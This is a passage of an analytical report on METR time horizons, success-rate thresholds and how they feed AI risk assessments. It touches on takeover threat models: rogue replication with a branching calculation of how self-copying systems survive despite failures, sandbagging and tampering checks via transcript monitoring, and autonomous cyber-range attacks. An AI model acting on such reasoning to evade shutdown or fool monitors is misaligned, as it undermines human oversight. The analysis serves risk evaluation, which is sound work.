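An attacker who can choose targets freely should usually move on after a failure. In the example based on GPT-5's results, an attempt has a 50 percent chance of success on a new target, but only 17 percent on a target where one attempt has already failed. A second attempt on the same target is worthwhile only if it takes less than about a third as much work as starting on a new one, which could be true if most of the work goes into finding and studying targets.

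Attempts on separate targets can succeed or fail together. A hundred companies that run the same software with the same settings may count as little more than one target when calculating the chance of at least one success, but an attack that works on one may work on all hundred. For a given average success rate, similarity between targets does not change the expected number of successes, which is the number of targets times that rate. It does make both total failure and very large harm more likely, so an assessor who is mainly worried about the worst outcomes should not find it reassuring.

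Running attempts in parallel leaves these probabilities unchanged if the runs share no information, but it changes the effect of detection. An attacker who makes one attempt at a time may have to stop when a defender notices a failure, while one who starts a hundred at once may finish before anyone responds. In the parallel case, the number of copies the attacker can run matters more than the chance that a failure ends the effort. However, parallel runs can't learn from one another's failures, and many simultaneous failures may be easier to notice.

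The distinction between one task and many also applies to sustained operation. All-of-k success on a benchmark measures whether an agent can repeat the same task without failing. By Zhao's estimates, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have an even chance of ten successes in a row at a task length where its single-run success rate is 61 to 73 percent. A system that must keep itself running would face different problems from day to day, and success at one is weaker evidence of success at the next. If the tasks were unrelated, it would need a success rate of 93.3 percent on each to have an even chance of completing ten in a row.

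## How the choice of level moves threshold-crossing dates

Risk assessors often convert a horizon into a threshold-crossing date, the date on which the projected horizon reaches a length they consider dangerous. Most projections extend an exponential trend, so they need only a starting horizon and a doubling time, the time the best measured horizon takes to double across successive models. A different success-rate level changes the starting horizon and therefore the date.

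### Converting a ratio of horizons into months

Let H be today's horizon at some level and D the doubling time in months. After m months the horizon is H × 2^(m/D), so it reaches a dangerous length L when

m = D × log₂(L/H)

If the horizons at two levels grow at the same rate, subtracting one crossing time from the other cancels L:

gap between dates = D × log₂(ratio of the two horizons)

The gap is therefore the same whether the dangerous length is a day or a year. For example, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a 50 percent horizon of 162 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 30 minutes, a ratio of 5.4. This puts the 80 percent horizon log₂(5.4) = 2.43 doublings behind. It reaches any given length about 9 months later if horizons double every 3.6 months, and about 17 months later if they double every 7 months.

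On METR's logistic curve with slope b, the horizon at level p is log₂(1/p − 1)/b doublings longer than the 50 percent horizon, or shorter if the result is negative. With this agent's slope of 0.82, the 10 percent horizon is 3.9 doublings longer. The table shows how far changing the level moves the threshold-crossing date for an agent with a ratio of 5.4.

| Change of level | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.3 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
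|---|---|---|---|
| From 50 to 80 percent | 17 months later | 10 months later | 9 months later |
| From 50 to 10 percent, logistic curve | 27 months earlier | 17 months earlier | 14 months earlier |
| From 50 to 10 percent, Weibull curve | 18 months earlier | 11 months earlier | 9 months earlier |
| From 50 to 10 percent, constant hazard | 12 months earlier | 7 months earlier | 6 months earlier |

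At a 3.6-month doubling time, a 10 percent level brings the crossing date forward by 14 months on the logistic curve but only 6 months on the constant-hazard curve, so the choice of curve matters nearly as much as the choice between the 50 and 80 percent levels.

For an attacker with ten tries at a single target, Zhao's estimates imply a success-rate level of about 34 percent, which moves the threshold-crossing date only about 4 months earlier at the same doubling time. Treating the tries as independent would move it 17 months earlier.

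Faster progress shortens the gap between crossing dates, because changing the level shifts the date by a fixed number of doublings and each doubling takes less time. One crossing therefore gives less warning of the next. Suppose a developer needs a year to build a safeguard and starts when the 50 percent horizon reaches the dangerous length. If the horizon doubles every 7 months, the safeguard is ready 5 months before the 80 percent horizon reaches that length, but if it doubles every 3.6 months, the safeguard is 3 months late.

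Faster growth does not shrink the gap between the two crossing dates relative to the time remaining. If the 50 percent horizon is four doublings from the threshold, the 80 percent horizon is 6.4 doublings away and will take about 60 percent longer to reach it.

### Measured doubling times

METR's March 2025 paper found a doubling time of 212 days (about 7 months) for models released since 2019. In January 2026, METR estimated 131 days (about 4.3 months) for models released since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Kinniment and colleagues estimated 3.6 months in November 2026.

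The January estimate of the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 was 196 days, so much of the drop to 131 days comes from starting the trend later rather than from faster progress. Starting it in 2024 gave 89 days. At a ratio of 5.4, the gap between the 50 and 80 percent dates is about 16 months with the 196-day doubling time and 7 months with the 89-day one, even though all three estimates come from the same update.

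New tasks also contributed. On the old collection, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The enlarged collection lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two figures describe slightly different quantities.

*metr time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about the January update, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The tenfold yearly growth in the post's title means a doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no such slowdown yet.

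Doubling times are more robust than horizons. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, which would change a 9-month gap between the crossing dates for two success-rate levels by less than a month. If all human times were off by a factor of 2.3 in the same direction, every crossing date would move by about 4 months at a 3.6-month doubling time, but the gap between levels would stay the same.

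If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, their times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's data show. ErnestScribbler could not test for this possible bias.

### Whether horizons at different levels grow alike

The formula for the gap assumes that horizons grow at the same rate at both success levels. The March 2025 paper supports this assumption, with doubling times of 212 days at 50 percent and 213 days at 80 percent. But both figures come from the same two-parameter curves, so they are not independent, and they agree whenever the slope of those curves has no trend over time.

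METR fits a separate slope for each agent, so the agreement in growth across success-rate levels shows that slopes had no clear trend up to early 2025. In Barry's best-predicting fit, all agents share one slope, which guarantees equal growth at every level. An analyst who uses that fit can't cite equal growth as a finding.

A similar problem limits what we can learn from *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026). It estimates the difficulty of tasks in several benchmarks based on which models solved them, then converts difficulty into task length using METR's data on how long tasks take humans. Difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, which accounted for 81 percent of the variation. The 50 percent horizon doubled about every six months, broadly in line with METR's long-run trend, although the conversion still depends on METR's data.

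In their model, the chance of success depends on a model's ability, a task's difficulty, and the task's discrimination, which is how sharply success rises with ability:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a × (θ − b)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty (not the slope of METR's curve), and a is the task's discrimination. The tasks a model solves 80 percent of the time are (ln 4)/a easier than those it solves half the time. This gap is the same for every model because a is a property of the task. If discrimination does not change with difficulty, the horizons at both levels therefore grow at the same rate.

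Liu and colleagues also counted a METR task as solved if a model succeeded in at least half its runs. This rule treats a model that always solves a task the same as one that solves it half the time, although that difference separates the two levels. Their study is therefore useful evidence about how fast horizons grow at 50 percent, but weak evidence that they grow as fast at other levels.

The ratios of individual agents vary more. In the comments on *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, a commenter listed ratios of 4.3 to 6.8 for OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and saw no consistent trend. The post's author replied that the slopes of OpenAI's models had become shallower over time, with a p-value of about 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a trend this strong about one time in 25. Across all companies the trend became statistically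 significant only with Claude Opus 4.5, whose ratio was 10.6.

Results from later agents do not establish whether the slope has a trend. The ratio is 10.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, 6.3 for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At a 3.6-month doubling time, ratios from 3.9 to 10.6 correspond to gaps of 7 to 12 months. Using one agent's ratio to move a crossing date therefore introduces an error of a few months even if the slope has no trend.

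A steady change in slope would have larger effects. Suppose the 50 percent horizon doubles every 3.6 months while the slope falls from 0.82 to 0.6 within a year. The 80 percent horizon then doubles every 4.9 months, and the 10 percent horizon every 2.5 months. Suppose also that the 80 percent horizon starts 2.43 doublings below the 50 percent horizon. If the ratio between them kept widening at that pace, the 80 percent horizon would reach 16 times today's 50 percent horizon about 17 months after the 50 percent horizon did, compared with 9 months if the slope stayed constant. When horizons at different success rates grow at different speeds, an assessor has to project each one separately, and the delay between their crossing dates depends on the task length considered dangerous.

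The ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons can also change without any change in how reliable agents are. A horizon lengthens quickly as it passes through the flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. An improving agent's 50 percent horizon passes through first, which raises the ratio, and the ratio falls again when the 80 percent horizon follows. A ratio measured in between would be too high for projecting dates at longer task lengths.

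### Published crossing dates

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) projected horizons at both levels in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether companies will build their own software instead of buying it. They fitted straight lines to the logarithms of METR's horizons for leading models, once with data starting in 2023 and once with data starting in 2019. At 50 percent, the doubling time since 2023 was 129 days (95 percent interval, 102 to 154).

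If that trend continues, the 50 percent horizon will reach a work-week of 40 hours around December 2026 and a work-month of 167 hours around September 2027. On the slower trend since 2019, those dates are November 2027 and November 2028. The 80 percent horizon reaches a work-month in September 2028 on the faster trend and August 2030 on the slower one. It reaches a work-year of 2,000 hours between January 2030 and August 2032.

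Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent delays the work-month threshold by 12 months on the faster trend and 21 months on the slower one. The slower trend's dates imply a doubling time of about 5.8 months at 50 percent and 6.7 months at 80 percent. Rounding to whole months could explain part of this difference, but probably not all.

The same projection can give a date for an attacker who needs only a 10 percent success rate. Starting from September 2027, with a 129-day doubling time and a ratio of 5.4, it puts the 10 percent horizon at a work-month in about May 2026 on the logistic curve, October 2026 on the Weibull curve and February 2027 with a constant hazard. Whether that threshold has already been crossed depends on which curve is used, and the data can't settle that choice.

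Malo and colleagues call their dates extrapolations of benchmark performance, not forecasts of when agents will reliably build and maintain products. Their intervals include uncertainty from the choice of models but not from METR's choice of tasks. They also tested such a trend on past data by fitting it to models released in 2023 and 2024 and comparing its predictions with eight later leading models. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted, by a median factor of 3.6, or nearly two doublings. This error was almost as large as the effect of switching between the 50 and 80 percent levels.

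The first of their dates looks about right so far, if the working-week horizon that The Information reported in November is at 50 percent success. Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 was more cautious, with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. At a 3.6-month doubling time, going from 24 to 40 hours takes less than three months.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses the 80 percent horizon. The scenario depends on agents taking over long software projects from people. The 80 percent level is the better of METR's two levels for this purpose, because a company relying on agents would have to find and repair every failure. An attacker who can ignore failures could use agents for tasks of the same length earlier than the scenario's dates suggest.

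Readers who check the forecast against METR's headline 50 percent horizons could easily conclude, wrongly, that it was accurate. In August 2025, a commenter replying to tdo read one of the project's curves as predicting an 80 percent horizon of four hours by the end of that year. The longest 50 percent horizon at the end of the year was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, but that agent's 80 percent horizon was only about 27 minutes, three doublings short of the forecast.

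The commenter considered GPT-5's 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against the curve and could not imagine a model reaching eight times that by the end of the year. None did, but Malo and colleagues report an 80 percent horizon of 3.1 hours, more than seven times GPT-5's, for a model released in April 2026, so the curve's forecast was too early only by months.

The curve is superexponential, meaning each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the gap between the dates when the two levels cross a dangerous length shrinks the further away that length is. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and the 80 percent horizon is 2.43 doublings behind the 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon will then cross a length four doublings above today's 50 percent horizon about 5 months after the 50 percent horizon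 does. If every doubling took 3.6 months, the gap would be about 9 months.

The difference between benchmarks and ordinary work could move dates further than any of these choices. Naam found ratios of 33 and 41 between extrapolated and internal company horizons. These equal 5.0 and 5.4 doublings, or 18 and 19 months at a 3.6-month doubling time, about twice the effect of moving from 50 to 80 percent. The delay would be longer if horizons in real work grow more slowly than benchmark horizons, as Naam found OpenAI's internal horizon did between June and October 2026. For harms that require agents to do messy work inside organisations, using unadjusted benchmark horizons may therefore cause a larger error than choosing the wrong success-rate level.

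### Using people's own success rate as the level

METR applies the same success-rate levels to tasks of every length, but people also fail more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes comparing agents with the people METR hired to time its tasks. An agent's horizon would then be the task length up to which it succeeds more often than those people do.

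METR's logistic curve gives these people a 50 percent horizon of 98 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of only about 8 minutes. Their success rate falls to 22 percent on 16-hour tasks. By August 2025, GPT-5 had longer horizons than they did at both levels. It was more reliable than they were on tasks of up to about four and a half hours, the length at which both would succeed roughly 36 percent of the time.

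The new horizon is the point where the two success curves cross. If the agent has a 50 percent horizon h and slope b, and the people have a 50 percent horizon g and slope c, the curves cross at

X = (h^b / g^c)^(1/(b − c))

Measured this way, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50 percent horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. On these trends, the horizon for matching people would reach a month in December 2026, and the 50 percent horizon would reach it in November 2030. (The post appears to count a month as about 720 hours, so these dates are not comparable with those for a 167-hour work-month.)

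Growth is faster partly because the success rate agents have to match falls as tasks get longer. It is also faster because the slope of the agents' curves has moved closer to that of the human curve. As b approaches c, the exponent in the formula grows without limit, and so does the horizon. The author therefore prefers a hyperbolic trend, in which the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date because agents outperform people at every task length. A standard statistical comparison strongly favoured this trend over an exponential one, but the result depended heavily on which models were included.

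METR has said that the people it hired had little incentive to finish long tasks, so their success rates may be too low. The post tests this by assuming higher success rates on 16-hour tasks and adjusting the rates at other lengths to fit. The table gives the results, with the two horizons in its last row calculated from the post's figures.

| Human success rate at 16 hours | Horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | Projected date when agents beat people at every length |
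|---|---|---|---|
| 22 percent, as measured | 440 minutes | 444 billion minutes | September 2026 |
| 50 percent | 39 minutes | 36 minutes | December 2026 |
| 80 percent | about 13 minutes | about 6 minutes | April 2027 |

With the measured human curve, Opus 4.5 has a horizon of more than 800,000 years, because its own curve has almost the same slope. If people's true success rate on 16-hour tasks is 50%, its horizon is 36 minutes, slightly shorter than an older model's. The author warns against taking the 800,000-year figure literally and calls for better human data.

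Newer agents also show how unstable the measure is. The formula gives a horizon of roughly 170 hours for GPT-5.4 and about 25 hours for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both have longer 50 percent horizons than Opus 4.5 but steeper slopes. An assessor tracking this measure across releases would conclude that agents had become far less capable in early 2026.

The projected dates differ by only seven months between the weakest and strongest assumptions about people, which the author finds somewhat reassuring. But all three dates assume a hyperbolic trend. Extending the trend in slopes instead, which the author considers less reliable, gives a date around 2029. The assumed shape of the trend therefore affects the date more than the quality of the human data does.

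The proposal corrects a problem with fixed levels in arguments about replacing human workers. On METR's logistic curve, the people it hired would complete only about 7 percent of 167-hour tasks, so it's hard to see why an agent should need 50 or 80 percent to count as their equal. The human success rate is a sensible comparison for research automation, or for an attacker choosing between agents and hired experts, once someone has measured it properly.

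A success-rate level based on human performance is a poor guide to whether a harm will occur, because the success rate that a harm requires does not depend on how well people do. The post accepts that a fixed level is better for judging whether a model meets an absolute standard of reliability. An agent that only matched METR's testers on 16-hour tasks, succeeding 22 percent of the time, would have a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once against ten unrelated targets.

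## Whether describing horizons by usefulness misleads risk assessment

A reader can test a risk argument that uses a task horizon by asking at each step whether the agent's failures would prevent the harm. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published in November 2025, is a good case for this test because METR set out its full reasoning from a measured horizon to a conclusion about catastrophic risk.

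### How METR argued that the risk was low

METR considered two developments it regards as precursors to an AI takeover. The first is research automation, which METR defined as AI speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, or otherwise causing a rapid intelligence explosion. The second is rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of people, and evade shutdown.

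METR had already judged that further incremental development beyond GPT-5 was very unlikely to lead to either. It had defined "incremental" as an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. That definition is somewhat circular, because it limits in advance the capability gain that the assessment is supposed to predict. The new assessment therefore covered a fixed period, the next six months.

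METR started from the measured 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then estimated what horizon OpenAI's models might reach by April 2026. It resampled its data many times, each time calculating a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a horizon for this one. It also started the growth 60 days early, in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally before the release. The 97.5th percentile of the projections was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most reasonable ways of extending the trend would give less than 20 hours, and used that as its final upper bound.

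METR inferred from this that OpenAI's agents would probably still fail more than half the time at tasks that take an expert over 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. It expected the 80 percent horizon to be about a quarter as long as the 50 percent horizon, so agents would also fail more than a fifth of the time at day-long tasks. It added that agents usually do worse in real settings than on benchmarks. Agents that could solve hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR concluded that neither tenfold research acceleration nor rogue replication was likely within six months unless the trend broke.

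Some of the premises came from OpenAI. METR did not verify OpenAI's assurances, which included a statement that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI also had to approve the publication, although METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

### Whether the failures would prevent the harm

For tenfold research acceleration, reliability clearly matters. Suppose that giving a task to an agent and checking the result takes a fraction c of the time a person would need to do the task, and that the person redoes every task the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the speed-up is

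1 / (c + 1 − p)

With c at 5 percent, a success rate of 50 percent makes the person 1.8 times as fast, and 80 percent makes them 4 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires a 95 percent success rate. The argument is stronger because METR's levels of 50 and 80 percent are lower than the harm requires, and even an agent that succeeds at 80 percent of day-long tasks falls well short of the rate it would need.

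But researchers can give agents shorter tasks. On a success curve with a 50 percent horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes and METR's fourfold ratio, an agent succeeds at 93 percent of one-hour tasks. The formula then gives a speed-up of about 8, provided that people can divide the work into hour-long pieces and check each one in three minutes. Failure rates on long tasks therefore can't support METR's conclusion on their own. The conclusion depends more on METR's other premise, that in at least some areas, reviewing, correcting and understanding an agent's code takes over 10 percent of the time needed to write it. This would keep the speed-up in those areas below ten even if the agent never failed.

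Reliability also matters for rogue replication, as it does for sustained operation generally. METR expects that a system hiding from law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams would need to be robust in operations much more complex than its test tasks. This is plausible for one system trying to survive, but less so for a system that can copy itself cheaply. Suppose each copy has a 50 percent chance of failing before it can reproduce, and otherwise leaves three working copies in its place. The chance q that the whole line eventually dies out then satisfies

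q = 0.5 + 0.5q³

which gives 62 percent. The line has a 38 percent chance of surviving indefinitely even though half of all copies fail. The example assumes that copies fail independently. If investigators who find one copy can trace the others, a single mistake could end the whole effort, and METR's emphasis on reliability would be right.

METR also used an 80 percent horizon to argue that the model had probably not tampered with the evaluation. It thought the model's 80 percent horizon was unlikely to exceed two hours, and took this as a sign that the model was not reliable enough for sophisticated sabotage. The inference is reasonable, because a model hiding its abilities has to succeed in every run to avoid being caught. METR examined 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning and found no sign of deliberate underperformance. If deliberate underperformance were visible in 5 percent of transcripts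 and METR's checks caught 79 percent of those cases, the rate at which its monitor caught artificial examples, METR would have had a 96 percent chance of noticing at least one. However, METR considers its evidence weak because the sample was small and covered only some kinds of test.

The argument can't support any conclusion about misuse, which METR did not assess. METR also left out most sabotage of AI developers by their own models, which it had covered for GPT-5, because it had trouble deciding which kinds to include. For both misuse and sabotage, one success may be enough. On the curve with a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes, an agent succeeds at 40 percent of 20-hour tasks. METR could correctly describe that agent as failing more than half the time, but the agent would have a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once if it attempted such a task against each of ten unrelated targets.

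METR ran two tasks of more than 20 hours, a stargazing program and a text adventure game. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each, counting attempts by an early version of the model. Five failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 45 percent on a task, so these runs are weak evidence about an attacker who needs only one success.

### What later OpenAI models scored

The projection covered only OpenAI, so the fair comparison is with OpenAI's later models. METR had measured three of them by April 2026 on its enlarged task collection. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also scored higher on this collection than it had on the smaller one. The last column of the table gives 10 percent horizons calculated from the two measured horizons. The lower figure uses the Weibull curve, and the higher uses METR's logistic curve.

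| OpenAI model | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Calculated 10 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 3 hours 57 minutes | 41 minutes | 25 to 64 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 hours 34 minutes | 55 minutes | 53 to 149 hours |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 hours 30 minutes | 47 minutes | 61 to 186 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 hours 42 minutes | 54 minutes | 40 to 106 hours |

All three later models had 50 percent horizons of less than half the projected 13 hours 25 minutes, and adjusting the projection for the new tasks would widen the gap. Their 80 percent horizons were proportionally even further below the roughly three hours that METR's fourfold ratio implied.

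The projection held for every OpenAI model that METR measured in the period, but the comparison omits GPT-5.5, the model most likely to have departed from the projection. GPT-5.5 was public by early May 2026, but METR still listed it among the models without a horizon. In AISI's tests of cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the earlier trend.

Models from other companies don't contradict the projection, but they matter to anyone who took it as a limit on the whole industry. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview had one of at least 16 hours that spring. By then METR had recognised that single-model assessments were narrow, and in a November 2025 progress report it planned to assess each company as a whole and combine the results into assessments of the industry (METR, 2025).

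At the 10 percent level, by contrast, the calculated horizon is above 20 hours for every model in the table, on both curves. METR chose its 20-hour bound for harms that need reliability, so this does not refute METR. But someone who used that bound to argue that a model was too weak for misuse would have been wrong to find the low 50 percent horizons reassuring.

### The charge against the usefulness framing

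People often describe horizons as if the AI were a worker. METR defines a horizon, in the note by one of its main authors, as the amount of serial human labour that AI can replace with a 50 percent success rate. The newsletter Natural 20 likewise describes the chart as showing "how much human labor the AI replaced". People who think of horizons this way naturally ask how often they could trust the agent with a task, which leads them to higher success rates, such as 99 percent.

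The objection is that describing horizons by usefulness carries over into arguments about harm, where it may not belong. An employer would consider a worker who fails half of all assignments useless, but an attacker who can discard the failures would consider the same record excellent. A reader who thinks like the employer may be reassured by "fails more than half the time" without asking whether failures matter to the attacker.

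The same framing can exaggerate what agents can do. Natural 20 reported that Claude Opus 4.5 could "reliably" complete tasks that take experts over five hours, but it succeeded only about half the time at that length. Newsroom America relays MIT Technology Review's observation that people often misinterpret METR's chart because the measures behind it are complex. The usefulness framing seems to lead people both to overestimate how much work agents can take over and to underestimate how much harm they could do by succeeding occasionally.

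In a 2024 example protocol for testing whether models could act dangerously on their own, METR responded to the objection that a model able to do a task 10 percent of the time is already risky. METR agreed that going from 0 to 10 percent should count for more than going from 70 to 80 percent. But most of the protocol's tasks were routine ones that a model would have to do reliably to accumulate resources and become hard to shut down. A model that succeeds at them 10 percent of the time is extremely unlikely to complete dozens in a row.

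For tasks such as building a bioweapon, where one success in many parallel attempts would matter, METR suggested a different test, in which evaluators give the agent ten times the budget and let it choose between parallel attempts, successive retries and one large effort. Irregular's measure of cost per success is based on a similar idea. Neither is a proposal to publish 10 percent horizons, but both are based on the view that an agent can be dangerous even if it usually fails.

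### How well the replies hold up

METR chose the 50 percent level for statistical reasons, not as a judgement about usefulness, but the objection is about how people use it. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max assessment, METR itself treated a success rate below 50 percent on 20-hour tasks as evidence of low risk. This was reasonable because the two harms it considered require reliability, not because the 50 percent level is statistically convenient.

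Another reply is that agents do better on benchmarks than in real settings, so even the 50 percent horizon may overstate the real danger. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as METR first measured it, the logistic 10 percent horizon is about 15 times as long as the 50 percent horizon. If horizons in real settings are one-fifteenth as long as on the benchmark and the slope stays the same, the benchmark's 50 percent horizon equals the real 10 percent horizon. With Naam's ratios of 33 and 41, the real 10 percent horizon would be shorter than the benchmark's 50 percent horizon.

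However, those ratios came from companies' internal work, and the gap may be much smaller for an attack. Newsroom America's account of METR's November 2026 update notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Breaking into a computer system is closer to coding and mathematics, because the attacker can usually tell at once whether the attempt worked. Attackers can also choose the targets that most resemble the tests.

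Agents can handle some of this difficulty, as they did in Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI planted no route through the network and told the models only to recover an administrator's password hash. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours.

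The test was still easier than many real attacks. Nobody was monitoring the network or responding to incidents, and AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI's caveats support a discount for realism, but not one as large as 15 or 40.

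A stronger reply is that many severe harms require sustained reliability. This is correct for the harms METR assessed, with some doubt about systems that copy themselves. But it doesn't support the 50 percent level in particular, because such harms usually require a much higher success rate.

The last, practical reply is that if evaluators used a 10 percent level, nearly every leading model would exceed the threshold, and the warning would no longer distinguish one model from another. This would happen with METR's 20-hour bound, since on the logistic curve GPT-5 already had a 10 percent horizon of about 34 hours in August 2025.

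The number of models that exceed a threshold depends on the task length as well as the success-rate level. If success falls with task length at the same rate as for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, requiring a 10 percent horizon of 20 hours is the same as requiring a 50 percent horizon of 82 minutes. A 10 percent horizon of 1,000 hours corresponds to a 50 percent horizon of about 69 hours, which is longer than the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra. So if the dangerous task is that long, few models may reach the threshold even at a low success-rate level. If the task is short and one success is enough, a warning about every leading model may be correct.

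AISI's experience suggests that when every model passes a test, building harder tasks is better than demanding higher success rates on the same ones. According to the technology news site The Decoder, every leading model has fully solved AISI's basic cyber tasks since at least February 2026. AISI built a series of harder simulated networks, ending with Zero Energy.

### Setting thresholds low because so much is unknown

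METR's 2024 protocol recommended very conservative thresholds because the right ones were uncertain. The rationale was that evaluators knew little about which capabilities were dangerous, and that a developer could pause and investigate at modest cost. Crossing a threshold would usually mean that the developer should delay and build better tests, not immediately take expensive precautions.

The protocol summarised an agent's results in a single horizon, calculated differently from today's. Evaluators sorted tasks into seven levels of length, each four times as long as the one before, and averaged the success rates within each level. They added up the seven averages to get a score L and converted it to hours:

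H = 4^L / 60

A model's horizon is roughly the task length at which its failures on shorter tasks balance its successes on longer ones. METR believed that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophic harm through autonomous action, even after a fourfold increase in scale. It called this a very conservative bound.

By November 2025, METR was willing to accept a measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and a projected one of up to 20 hours. It had earlier set a low threshold because it knew little about agents, and had since found that they improved fairly smoothly and performed worse in the real world than on benchmarks. That is a fair reason to relax the threshold, but the evidence came mostly from ordinary use, which shows more about how useful agents are than about how often an attacker could succeed with them.

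METR also gave examples of how its single score could hide rare successes on long tasks. One imaginary agent completes 70 percent of tasks that take a person a few minutes and 20 percent of month-long ones, for an overall horizon of 2.8 hours. Another completes 85 percent of tasks lasting a few hours and no week-long or month-long ones, for a horizon of 8.2 hours. An employer would probably choose the second agent, but someone worried about a month-long attack would fear the first more, despite its shorter horizon. METR advised treating the first pattern as a red flag and assuming that the score was misleading.

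### Counting any full success

AISI uses both a high success-rate level and a very low one, for different purposes. To track progress, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses 80 percent horizons on narrow cyber tasks. In February 2026, AISI estimated that these horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It limited each run to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

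AISI reports a simulated network as solved if a model completes the whole attack even once. It announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model to solve The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack, after the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. It would be equally accurate to describe this result, in the terms of METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as failing more than half the time at a 20-hour task.

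METR's 2024 protocol warned against thresholds based on whether a model ever succeeds, because the result depends so much on chance. Such a threshold can misclassify a model or give it a lower rating when the test is repeated, and a developer can rerun the evaluation until it gets the result it wants. The problem is serious when successes are very rare. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent would fail all ten of AISI's attempts 60 percent of the time, compared with only 3 percent of the time for a model with a true rate of 30 percent.

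The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests, and AISI later gave the figure as 3. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved it in 6 of 10. All of these results count as solved, so the classification is stable. The underlying success rates are much less certain, since three successes in ten are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

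AISI also publishes how many steps each model completes on average, which gives some warning before the first full success. The original version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. AISI reported at the time that the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 and never finished the attack. Completing half the steps does not mean doing half the harm to a victim, but a model that regularly gets that far is a better candidate for more runs than one that fails at the start.

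### Measuring research acceleration directly

For research automation, evaluators can avoid much of the argument about success-rate levels by measuring whether research has become faster. METR moved toward this view during 2026. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument did not account for the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. It also criticised the company's staff survey, partly for its small sample.

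The same objection applies to METR's own tenfold threshold from 2025. If checking takes 5 percent of a task's length, the speed-up formula implies that agents need a 95 percent success rate to make researchers ten times as fast, but only 55 percent to make them twice as fast. Agents could therefore be speeding up research substantially while an assessor still cited their failures as evidence of low risk.

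METR then examined Anthropic from the inside for about 11 weeks, from August to October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the method and results. The team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

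The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check that evidence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that METR accepts no payment for such work, although companies give it access to models and free use of them.

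The doubling refers to the progress of the models, while the tenfold threshold refers to the speed of the researchers, who are only one input to that progress. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that Anthropic was still far from the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a post written in a personal capacity, estimated how much faster the researchers would have to be for progress to double.

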